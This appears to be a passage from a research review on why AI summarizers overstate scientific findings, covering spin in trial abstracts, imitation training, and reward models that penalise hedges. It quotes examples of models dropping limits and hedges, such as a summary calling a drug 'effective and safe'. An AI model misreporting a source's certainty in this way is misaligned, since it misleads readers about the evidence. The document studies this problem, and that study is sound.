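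Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected claims the authors had overstated. Most of the added qualifications, however, were of no use to a careful reader.

An editor may want such corrections, but a summarizer that silently makes them misreports the source, as does one that drops the hedges. The numbers may not transfer from revising a paragraph to summarizing one, but the difference between polishing and checking probably matters for both. Unless the user wants a critique, a prompt for a summary should ask the model to keep the limits the source puts on its claims and not to decide how strong those claims ought to be.

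### A model cannot keep a limit it has not read

The strongest evidence for specific instructions comes from Singha Roy and colleagues' study of research agents that write reports. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one.

Their measure, SmoothScore, begins by extracting a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, together with any hedges. Once its two agents have collected the evidence for and against each one, the system groups that evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sit side by side. Finally, GPT-5 decides on the smallest repair that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, and the repair determines the score:

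| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | add a caveat |
| 3 | change the scope, comparison or confidence |
| 4 | narrow the conclusion substantially, or present it as mixed |
| 5 | replace the conclusion |

In one report, GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that building images from discrete tokens "appears more promising" than an approach centred on the image generator Stable Diffusion. This conclusion scored 4. One cited paper found that its token-based model beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings, but the model did worse on a benchmark in the same paper, and other cited papers favoured rival or mixed designs.

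Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. To check GPT-5's scoring, two people scored 73 conclusions. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first person 56% of the time, about as often as the second person did (58%). Of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, the first person agreed on only 62%. The scores are therefore better for comparing conditions than for measuring exactly how many conclusions are overstated.

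The researchers also counted how many of the pages cited in a report the agent had opened. These are the results for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 open-ended questions about AI research:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% | 1% |
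| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | unknown |

GPT-5.6 Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words. In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the pages it cited. A snippet that short from the dulaglutide abstract could easily stop before the doses or the BMI result, and no instruction can make a model keep a detail it never received. The figures for the two Claude models may understate how much they read, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content encrypted and the researchers could count only the pages the models fetched in full.

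Opening the cited pages is not enough either. QUEST, an open research agent, visited most of the pages it cited, and more than half of its conclusions still scored 3 or higher. But QUEST receives only extracts from those pages, which a second model selects to suit QUEST's stated purpose for the visit. This selection may leave out findings that would complicate QUEST's conclusion.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested the two possible remedies, reading and instructions, separately and together. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 61 of the questions again. In some runs they searched the web as before, and in others they received the full text of the documents that their first report had cited, with search turned off. Half of the conditions added instructions on how to calibrate conclusions. Among other things, these asked the models to "state the setting or conditions in which a result was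 shown", to point out disagreements between sources, and not to combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither remedy halved the rate on its own, although the instructions alone helped Claude Sonnet 5 considerably. Used together, the remedies lowered the rate by 17 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 36 points for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 10 and 27 points if their separate effects are added.

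On a question about training medical AI models across hospitals without pooling patient data, GPT-5.6 Luna recommended the same combination of safeguards in each version of its report. The recommendation scored 3 with web search and 3 with the documents alone. When Luna had both the documents and the instructions, it added that the sources did not show that such a design eliminates the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved to 1.

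The instructions list nearly the same faults that SmoothScore penalizes, so some improvement is unsurprising. The reports based on full documents were also 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, which left more room for conditions. The models received all the calibration instructions together, so nobody knows which of them helped.

For a summary of one study, it is better to give the model the text itself, such as a pasted abstract, than a title or a link. If the abstract leaves out an important limit, the model needs the full article.

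Neither these scores nor the rewriting tests support the 2025 advice to choose Claude. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's news rewrites were more certain than the findings they reported. Claude's SmoothScore figures come only from GPT-5's judgments, because the conclusions that people scored came from other systems. But when Liao and colleagues asked for revisions that would survive peer review, Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that altered the authors' claims least. Which model is most faithful depends on the task and the error one wants to avoid.

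### An instruction that names the limits

These results suggest an instruction for summarizing a trial abstract. It is an inference from the experiments, and no one has tested this wording:

> Summarize the abstract below in two or three sentences. For each main result, give the population, the treatment and dose, the comparator, the outcome and the duration, wherever the abstract states them. Keep the abstract's tense, its quantifiers (such as "some" or "75%") and its hedges (such as "may"). Report an association as an association. Mention main outcomes that did not change. Do not add advice, judgments such as "safe", or caveats that the abstract does not contain.

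The list of limits follows the calibration instructions for research agents, which required the conditions behind each result. The request to keep hedges extends the only instruction that removed the bias toward greater certainty. The instruction covers tense because Peters and colleagues found that readers interpret past-tense conclusions as narrower than generic ones. The ban on new caveats is a precaution against defensive writing. If naming an error does make some models commit it, the last sentence of the instruction should be removed.

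Some existing prompts name the details a summary should cover, but they were built for other purposes. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a system for deciding whether statements follow from clinical trial reports. Its prompts call for summaries that focus on the "type, dosage, frequency, and duration" of treatments, or on the number of participants and the outcome measures. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model pick out the sentences about a treatment and copy the key phrases exactly, including any dose, schedule and duration, before it writes a summary. Copying first seems a sensible way to preserve the limits on a claim, because the model can then refer to the exact words as it writes. Neither paper appears to test whether its prompts preserve scope better than a plain request.

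The closest thing to a test of such instructions is Williams's *Faithful by Design* (2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 200 trials from a public registry. The prompts supplied seven fields for each trial, including the number of participants, the treatments and the results. They also told the models to use no information from outside the record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator rated 51 of the outputs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The outputs did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. The instructions didn't stop the models from adding claims, and without a plainer prompt for comparison, the study can't show whether they helped.

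There is slightly better evidence for having a model work in steps. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries by humans and by five models without knowing who had written them. When the models had a one-line prompt, raters judged the human summary more faithful in 74% of comparisons. A detailed prompt for each type of document reduced this to 68%. It fell to 65% when the models first listed the key claims and their evidence, and to 64% when they checked a draft against the source and revised it. The test used only 120 documents, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, and it measured faithfulness in general rather than scope. Still, having a model list the population, dose, comparator and duration before it writes would take little extra work.

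A proper test would compare such a prompt with a plain request on the same abstracts and at the same length, and count each limit separately. It should also count invented details, because a model told to give a dose may invent one when the abstract doesn't include it.

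## Do summarizers learn spin from the human texts they are trained on?

Summarizers probably do learn spin from human texts, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Medical authors often spin disappointing results, scientists in many fields generalize freely, and the standard method trains a model to imitate such writing. Yet in one comparison, models changed the certainty of scientific findings about two to three times as often as human news writers did.

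### How often people overstate results

The best-known figures on spin come from null trials, which found no statistically significant difference between groups on their primary outcome, the result a trial is mainly designed to measure. Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 null trials with a clearly identified primary outcome. The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 42 of the 72 (58%), and the title did in 13 (18%).

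For example, in a breast cancer trial with 400 patients, the time until the cancer progressed did not differ significantly between the two drugs, but the abstract concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective" as the other and represented an additional treatment option. Researchers later rewrote the abstract to remove the spin, and their version said the drug "was not more effective". Failing to find a difference does not show that two treatments are equally good. Several audits found that claiming equivalence from such a result was the most common kind of spin in null trials, according to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017), a review of 35 reports on spin.

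Later audits found similar rates. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, put the rate of spin at 47% to 71% in abstracts of trials that fail to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. In cardiology, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%). Some audits fall outside this range. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts of null trials (78%), and *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports it in 25 of 71 trials (35%). Some of this variation may arise because spotting spin takes judgment and researchers define it differently.

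None of these rates describes abstracts in general. The 42 spun conclusions that Boutron and colleagues found make up only 7% of the 616 reports they started with, though they did not check all 616 for spin. Chiu and colleagues found that the median rate of spin in abstracts was 60.5% for null trials and 16.3% for trials not selected for a null result, though the 16.3% is based on only two measurements. The median was 31% for observational studies, which compare groups without assigning treatments.

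Auditors graded 474 abstracts of null trials and found a "high" level of spin in the conclusions of about 30%. Such conclusions might express no uncertainty, fail to mention that the primary outcome was not significant, or recommend the treatment for clinical use. A model that learned from these abstracts could come to overstate certainty and give unsupported advice, as well as slant results in the treatment's favour. Models could also learn to present associations as causal from abstracts of non-randomized treatment studies. In a sample of 128 such abstracts, 53% used causal language.

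Broad wording is also common in papers whose authors have nothing to hide. The 89% that DeJesus and her co-authors found in psychology is the share of articles with at least one generic in the title, highlights or abstract, so the share of sentences that are generic may be much lower. The share of articles was lower in medicine. In their 2024 review of four leading medical journals, Peters and colleagues read 533 complete articles and found generics about the results in 246 (46%). The rate was 12% in *JAMA* and 77% in *The Lancet*. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralization, whereas *The Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results, which may explain part of the gap. Articles with generics did not have larger or more international samples, so better evidence does not seem to be the reason for the broader wording.

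Press releases can add more spin. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* reports that a third of the releases exaggerated causal claims. When a release was exaggerated, 81% of the news articles were too, compared with 18% when it was accurate. A replication study by the same group also reports that a third or more of the releases gave stronger advice than the paper did, or applied research on animals or cells to humans. These releases date from 2011, and universities may have improved since; a later study is titled *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

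Much of the breadth in people's summaries of research therefore seems to come from the source text. For example, generics appeared in 48% of the summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, about the same as in the articles they summarized. A model that imitated these experts closely would repeat the generics in its sources but would be unlikely to add more.

### How training could pass the overstatement on

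When developers fine-tune a summarizer on research papers, they often use the authors' own abstracts as the summaries it should learn to produce. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026), for example, collects 44,946 machine-learning papers and makes the abstract one of three summaries for models to generate from the full text. Developers don't have to pay for abstracts, because authors have already written them, but those authors also had an interest in how their results looked.

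Developers usually train on such pairs by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the targets as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a loss,

loss = −log p(target | article)

and changes the model to reduce it. The loss is low if the model gives the target a high probability. It contains no term for whether the target is true or whether the article supports it, so an overstatement in the target counts as something to reproduce.

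Suppose that 60% of the targets for null trials are spun and 40% are neutral, and that nothing in an article reveals which kind of abstract its authors wrote. If the model gives the spun version probability q and the neutral version 1 − q, its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so a model that fits the targets perfectly gives the spun version a probability of 60%. A more careful model that gave it only 10% would have an average loss of 1.42 instead of 0.67, and further training would raise that probability towards 60%.

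How often readers see the spun version then depends on decoding. If the decoding procedure samples versions according to their probabilities, 60% of the summaries are spun, the same as in the training set. If it always picks the most likely version, all of them are spun.

By the same logic, imitation can also remove spin. If only 16% of the targets are spun, which is the median for trials not selected for a null result, a decoder that always picks the most likely version never produces the spun one. Imitation therefore makes a summarizer worse than the human writers it learned from only where most of their texts overstate, or where the model fails to distinguish texts that it should treat differently.

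Nearly all of the excess generalization that Peters and Chin-Yee measured in 2025 came from medicine, possibly because models lump medicine together with other sciences. Generalized conclusions were rare in the study's medical abstracts but common enough in the others to appear in slightly more than half of all the abstracts. A model that had learned one style for all of science would therefore write them for medical papers too. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it could hold even if the training texts contained no spin.

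### What a model learns from an article and its abstract

A summarizer trained on pairs of articles and abstracts learns how abstracts differ from articles. If both contain the same spin, the model learns to copy it, and its summary is no more favourable than the text it was given. The model learns to add spin only from pairs in which the abstract is more favourable than the article.

Such pairs may be less common than the headline rates suggest. In the cardiovascular trials, spin appeared in 67% of the main texts and 57% of the abstracts, so much of it was not confined to the abstracts. The difference doesn't show that abstracts were less prone to spin, because main texts are longer and have more room for it.

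The evidence that abstracts leave out unfavourable results is clearer. Chiu and colleagues describe 43 wound care trials with no clear primary outcome. Of these, 32 reported at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract. A model trained on such pairs of articles and abstracts would learn that a summary can omit non-significant results. LLaMA's summary of the dulaglutide trial omitted the non-significant finding on BMI, although the trial's abstract had included it.

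Training on medical abstracts may even make summarizers less likely to overgeneralize. Peters and colleagues found at least one generalized claim in 53% of the full articles, but only 20% of the medical abstracts in the 2025 study had one. Both samples came from the same four journals, though from different periods, and a long article has more room for a broad claim than a short abstract. Still, researchers publishing in these journals seem to leave many of their broad claims out of the abstract. A model that learned to summarize only from these abstracts should generalize less.

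### Targets that go beyond their sources

Some datasets use target summaries written by someone other than the paper's author. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collects 35,626 one- or two-sentence summaries from review articles whose authors annotate the most important items in their bibliographies. Each summary is paired with the abstract of the cited paper. The annotators were specialists who may have read the whole paper and knew what came after it, so they could use information that a model reading the abstract does not have.

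In one pair, the cited study traced a gene region that affects milk production in dairy cattle. According to the annotation, the paper shows how a method can be applied "in farm animals". This wording is defensible, since cattle are farm animals and the sentence is about a method. But a model trained on many such pairs could learn to replace the animals or patients in a study with a broader group.

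On average, 46% of the words in these human summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for five language models. New words do not necessarily add unsupported claims, since a good paraphrase also uses them. The models stayed closer to the source's vocabulary, but that does little to preserve a claim's scope, because deleting a few words can remove a limit.

Training targets may also come from another model. Besides abstracts, *SciZoom* includes a list of each paper's contributions. For 29,549 papers, Jang and colleagues could not extract an author-written list, so they had a small language model write one. Two people checked these lists for 50 papers and rated 92% of the items as fully supported by the paper, 8% as partly supported, and none as unsupported. But because each list has several items, a third of the papers had at least one that was only partly supported.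 The problems were mostly imprecise numbers. A summarizer trained on such lists would learn the other model's tendencies as well as those of human authors.

### Is imitation enough?

Belem and colleagues also ran their automatic judge on human-written news versions of the same scientific findings. The human versions changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news versions.

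If the models had reproduced the average human news text, their rates should have been close to 24%. The decoding procedure does not explain the gap either. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the procedure excluded only the least likely words. This is close to the random picking in the example above, which reproduces the human rate.

Belem and colleagues point out that the comparison was not controlled. The journalists were not asked to rewrite one particular sentence, and they may have had other information and an editor. The way the pairs were selected probably also favoured the human writers. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding, and a badly distorted version would be less likely to score that high. The true human rate could therefore be well above 24%.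 A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

A model might also imitate a stereotype of science journalism rather than typical science journalism. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest rates, often used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest rate and mostly kept phrases like "We find". But imitating a stereotype can't be the only cause, because the models also changed the certainty of many findings when asked for a plain paraphrase.

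The results for X-ray reports give some support to a broader version of the imitation theory, in which models learn the conventions of each kind of writing. Radiologists have well-established ways to express degrees of doubt, and the models distorted radiologists' sentences less often than scientific findings. But the difference could also come from how familiar the content is. A finding about one patient's lungs is new to the model, whereas a general scientific claim may resemble many sentences in its training data, and the model may fall back on a familiar, firmer wording. In both explanations the difference comes from training, but only the first requires the model to have learned how a genre expresses doubt.

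Perhaps models strengthen claims that the wider literature in their training data supports. For example, a model trained on hundreds of papers about a drug might turn "may help" into "helps". To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim, scored how strongly the answers supported or opposed it, and compared the scores with the direction and size of the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. If background knowledge explained the changes, the correlation should have been clearly positive. This weakens the defence that a more confident summary reflects background knowledge of the field, although a model's answer to a direct question may not capture everything that affects its writing.

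### Training on cleaned targets

Training two copies of the same summarizer, one on abstracts as published and the other on versions without spin, would directly test whether summarizers learn spin by imitation. If the second copy overstated less when both summarized the same new papers, spin in the training abstracts would be a cause of overstatement. If there was no difference, developers could leave the abstracts unchanged and look for other causes. None of the studies above ran this experiment. Belem and colleagues propose training on rewrites that preserve certainty, but they did not try it.

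*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 suitable pairs to test how models react to spin in the text they are given. Each pair matches an abstract of a cancer trial with spin to a neutral version of nearly the same length. The breast cancer abstract quoted earlier comes from this set. Thirty pairs would be enough for a first comparison of the two summarizers but far too few to train them.

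Cleaning thousands of abstracts by hand would be expensive, so a larger experiment would probably need software to find the spin. Ajdovec and colleagues tried this for one type of spin, in which a paper reports a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. They had small open models judge whether two descriptions referred to the same outcome. A vote among three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, though a program that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%. Older models trained specifically for the task did better. After detecting a changed outcome, the software would still have to rewrite the conclusion without introducing errors.

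Cleaning the targets could also make a model too cautious if it removed every confident sentence, including those that strong evidence supports. Each cleaned abstract would have to match the evidence in its paper, which takes more than adding hedges.

### Hedges are disappearing from machine-learning abstracts

The human texts are also changing, and language models may be part of the reason. Jang and colleagues compared papers submitted to four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so this is a change from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words. Stock phrases also spread. "Existing methods often" became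 ten times as common, though it still appeared in fewer than 1% of abstracts.

Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture should also have made assertive words more common. They think the loss of hedges alone suggests that language models remove caution when they edit text. This is plausible and matches the results of the rewriting experiments. But the evidence is a difference between two periods, and the comparison did not adjust for changes in the papers' topics.

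The size of the drop is also hard to explain by editing alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. To produce a drop of 22.8%, those abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedges if the others had kept theirs. Either authors at these conferences relied on models much more than that, which is possible because the sample runs to 2025, or something else contributed.

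If developers train new summarizers on these abstracts, maximum-likelihood training will fit the lower rate of hedging just as it fitted the higher one. The new models may then help to write the next round of abstracts. Whether each round would remove more hedges is unknown. In the closest experiment, Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty happened in the first round. For X-ray reports, certainty kept changing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

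Rewriting one sentence five times differs from training five generations of models, each on a mixture of old and new texts. A cautious developer could still take training targets only from papers published before ChatGPT. Belem and colleagues similarly chose abstracts from 2020 to be sure that people had written them. This would keep patterns introduced by models out of the training set, but the spin in human-written papers would remain.

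## Do preference training and reward models favour the broader claim?

Reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt, and preference training can turn a mild preference against hedges into a near-uniform habit of leaving them out. But nearly all the evidence comes from question answering, and nobody has shown that this is why summaries overstate research. There is hardly any evidence about limits other than hedges, such as a dose, a comparator or the past tense.

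### How votes become rewards

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the same abstract. One says that a drug "may help" and the other that it "helps", and they are otherwise identical. Developers usually assume that the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every summary y has a reward r(y) and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and solving for it gives

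r(y₁) − r(y₂) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of raters prefer "helps", the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The reward model has to learn such gaps from the votes. For each vote, its training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

With 60 votes against 40, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.41, so a reward model that fits the votes perfectly will reproduce the split. The gap depends only on how often people chose each version, not on their reasons or on whether the abstract supports "helps".

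### How a mild taste becomes a habit

Developers next adjust the summarizer to earn high rewards, but they penalize it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model they started with. If π(y) is the probability that the summarizer writes y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, training maximizes

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the summarizer's own outputs. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible summarizer is then

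π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

The odds of "helps" against "may help" are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). Starting from even odds, a gap of 0.41 with β = 1 gives odds of 1.5, so 60% of the summaries say "helps". With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the share is 98%. The table shows the share of unqualified summaries for other votes, again from even odds:

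| Raters who prefer the unqualified version | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows that the procedure does not inherently favour broad claims. If most raters preferred the hedge, the same arithmetic would make hedging nearly universal.

The result also depends on the reference model. One that wrote "helps" only 10% of the time would end up at 14% with β = 1 and at 86% with β = 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this distortion to the penalty and show that it occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without any penalty, the best summarizer always writes the version with the highest reward, even if it won the vote by only 51 to 49. The researchers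 call the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically vanish, "preference collapse". Their alternative replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the shares match the votes, so 60% of the summaries in the example would still drop the "may".

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the votes, a method called direct preference optimization. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the reward implicit in this method as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Apart from a constant, this is the formula above solved for the reward, so the same amplification applies.

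The calculation shows that a small preference could create a strong habit, but real training may stop well short of the optimum, and real summaries differ in many ways at once. Whether raters have that preference has to be tested.

### Do raters and reward models dislike doubt?

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on raters. It examines four public collections of votes, one of which covers summaries. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Plain text won 9% more often than hedged text, and it also beat text with phrases such as "I'm certain" by 9%. The plain statements that raters favoured have the same form as generics.

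That is a weaker preference than the 60 to 40 in the example. If 9% means 54.5% against 45.5%, full training with β = 0.1 would still take a model from 50% plain statements to 86%. But the published percentages combine all four collections, so they don't show whether the bias holds for the summaries.

Reward models can exaggerate the preferences in the votes they are trained on. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on these collections with questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap would mean that plain answers are preferred to hedged ones more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the test used short, formulaic answers and the votes concerned longer texts. Hedging about a country's capital is also a real flaw if the answer is easy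 to look up.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, even for answers that people had rejected. Model judges (general chatbots asked to grade answers) have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed either certainty or uncertainty, but penalised uncertainty more.

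Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a widely used ranking and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. A good reward model should prefer a wrong answer with this warning to the same answer without it, but all five preferred the version without it. Adding the warning to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

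This warning differs from the hedges that summaries lose, because "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the model's own uncertainty, whereas "the drug may help" reports the investigators' uncertainty. Penalizing the model's uncertainty can be reasonable if it can answer reliably, but penalizing a hedge that reports the investigators' uncertainty always makes the summary less faithful. None of these experiments tested whether reward models score the two differently. Reward models could in principle do so, because they receive the prompt along with the answer, and the prompt for a summary contains the abstract.

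### Do they also like broad claims?

The closest evidence on scope concerns vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one that makes many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. Its example contrasts a specific answer, that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk, with a vague one, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

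The researchers had GPT-4o write a specific and a vague answer to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. For each pair, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people. The reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did, and they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, about as often as random choice would. Three chatbots acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

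Vague answers and widened claims overlap only partly. LLaMA's statement that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" is too broad for its source but not especially vague, since it names a drug, an outcome and a population. Still, a reward model that scores "supports health" higher than a statement about visceral fat does little to train a summarizer to keep details.

This study also suggests that a small imbalance in the votes can grow while the reward model is being trained, before the penalty β plays any part. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In a controlled test, the trained reward models favoured jargon much more than people did. Across the five features studied, which also included length, lists and flattery, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12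 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

A summary that keeps the dose, comparator and duration needs extra words, which should raise its score from a reward model that favours long answers and lower it from one that favours short ones. Of the five models Fein and colleagues tested, the oldest favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized them. The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171, so the result may not apply to summaries that differ by only nine words.

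### Readers like clear summaries and miss the lost precision

Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o mini simplify expert-written summaries of computer science papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields compared the two versions and preferred the model's, finding it easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments and simpler in 70. On naturalness, they saw no difference in 42 judgments and favoured the original in 14.

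Readers' comments and highlights also showed that replacing technical terms with everyday paraphrases made the text less precise. One original reported that a program for analysing sentences scored 86.6% on a measure called F1 for sentences of up to 40 words, which was comparable to a named type of rival program. The simplified version kept the 40-word limit but changed F1 to "accuracy", reduced the rival to "another model" and added that the program "performed quite well". A reader from another field might well find this version clearer and could not easily tell what had changed.

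Computer scientists, who were told to preserve the strength and scope of the claims, later edited 47 of the summaries. The edited versions were slightly harder to read than the model's, with US school grades of 13.0 and 12.1 respectively on a standard readability formula. If raters vote for the text that is easier to understand, they may vote against some of these corrections.

Other readers preferred human summaries. When Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries, annotators ranked the human summary above each of the five models' summaries in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. The researchers argue that people casting a single overall vote can confuse fluency with content, which may explain why earlier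 studies found model summaries as good as human ones. Their own annotators also scored each quality separately and may have read more carefully than someone voting quickly.

Readers also tend to rely on statements that have no hedge. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginnings of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on them. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A summarizer that drops "may" can therefore change what people do, even if it doesn't add words that express certainty.

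### People and models judge generics differently

If raters disliked generics, preference training should make them rarer. The survey by Peters and colleagues suggests that people do dislike them, at least when asked directly. Its participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also ran the survey 50 times each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had predicted that laypeople would rate generic conclusions as the most widely applicable and the most credible, but the models' ratings were higher still. The table shows the difference from laypeople on five-point scales:

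| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models' ratings may sometimes be justified. One of the conclusions was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and DeepSeek often supported its ratings by citing related findings that a layperson might not know. Hedging lowered the models' ratings of breadth about as much as it lowered laypeople's. It lowered ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings slightly more than laypeople's, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

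The larger difference appeared when the survey asked how to report a significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 often chose the bare generic, whereas most people preferred "this study suggests". People often called the generic "overconfident", while ChatGPT-5's answers included the objection that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek's answers were as cautious as people's, and 48 of 50 used either "this study suggests" or the past tense.

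People's preference for "this study suggests" seems to conflict with the votes that Zhou and colleagues analysed. The difference may come from the task, because someone choosing the best wording for a finding thinks about scope, whereas someone comparing two complete answers may hardly notice one verb. The kind of hedge also matters. Participants in the survey often dismissed "might" as uninformative but thought that "this study suggests" balanced confidence and caution.

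Hedging lowered ratings of credibility, but the past tense did not. Raters who voted for the more credible summary would therefore select against hedges but not against the past tense. This makes preference training a better explanation for lost hedges than for the shift into the present tense.

### When a model casts the votes

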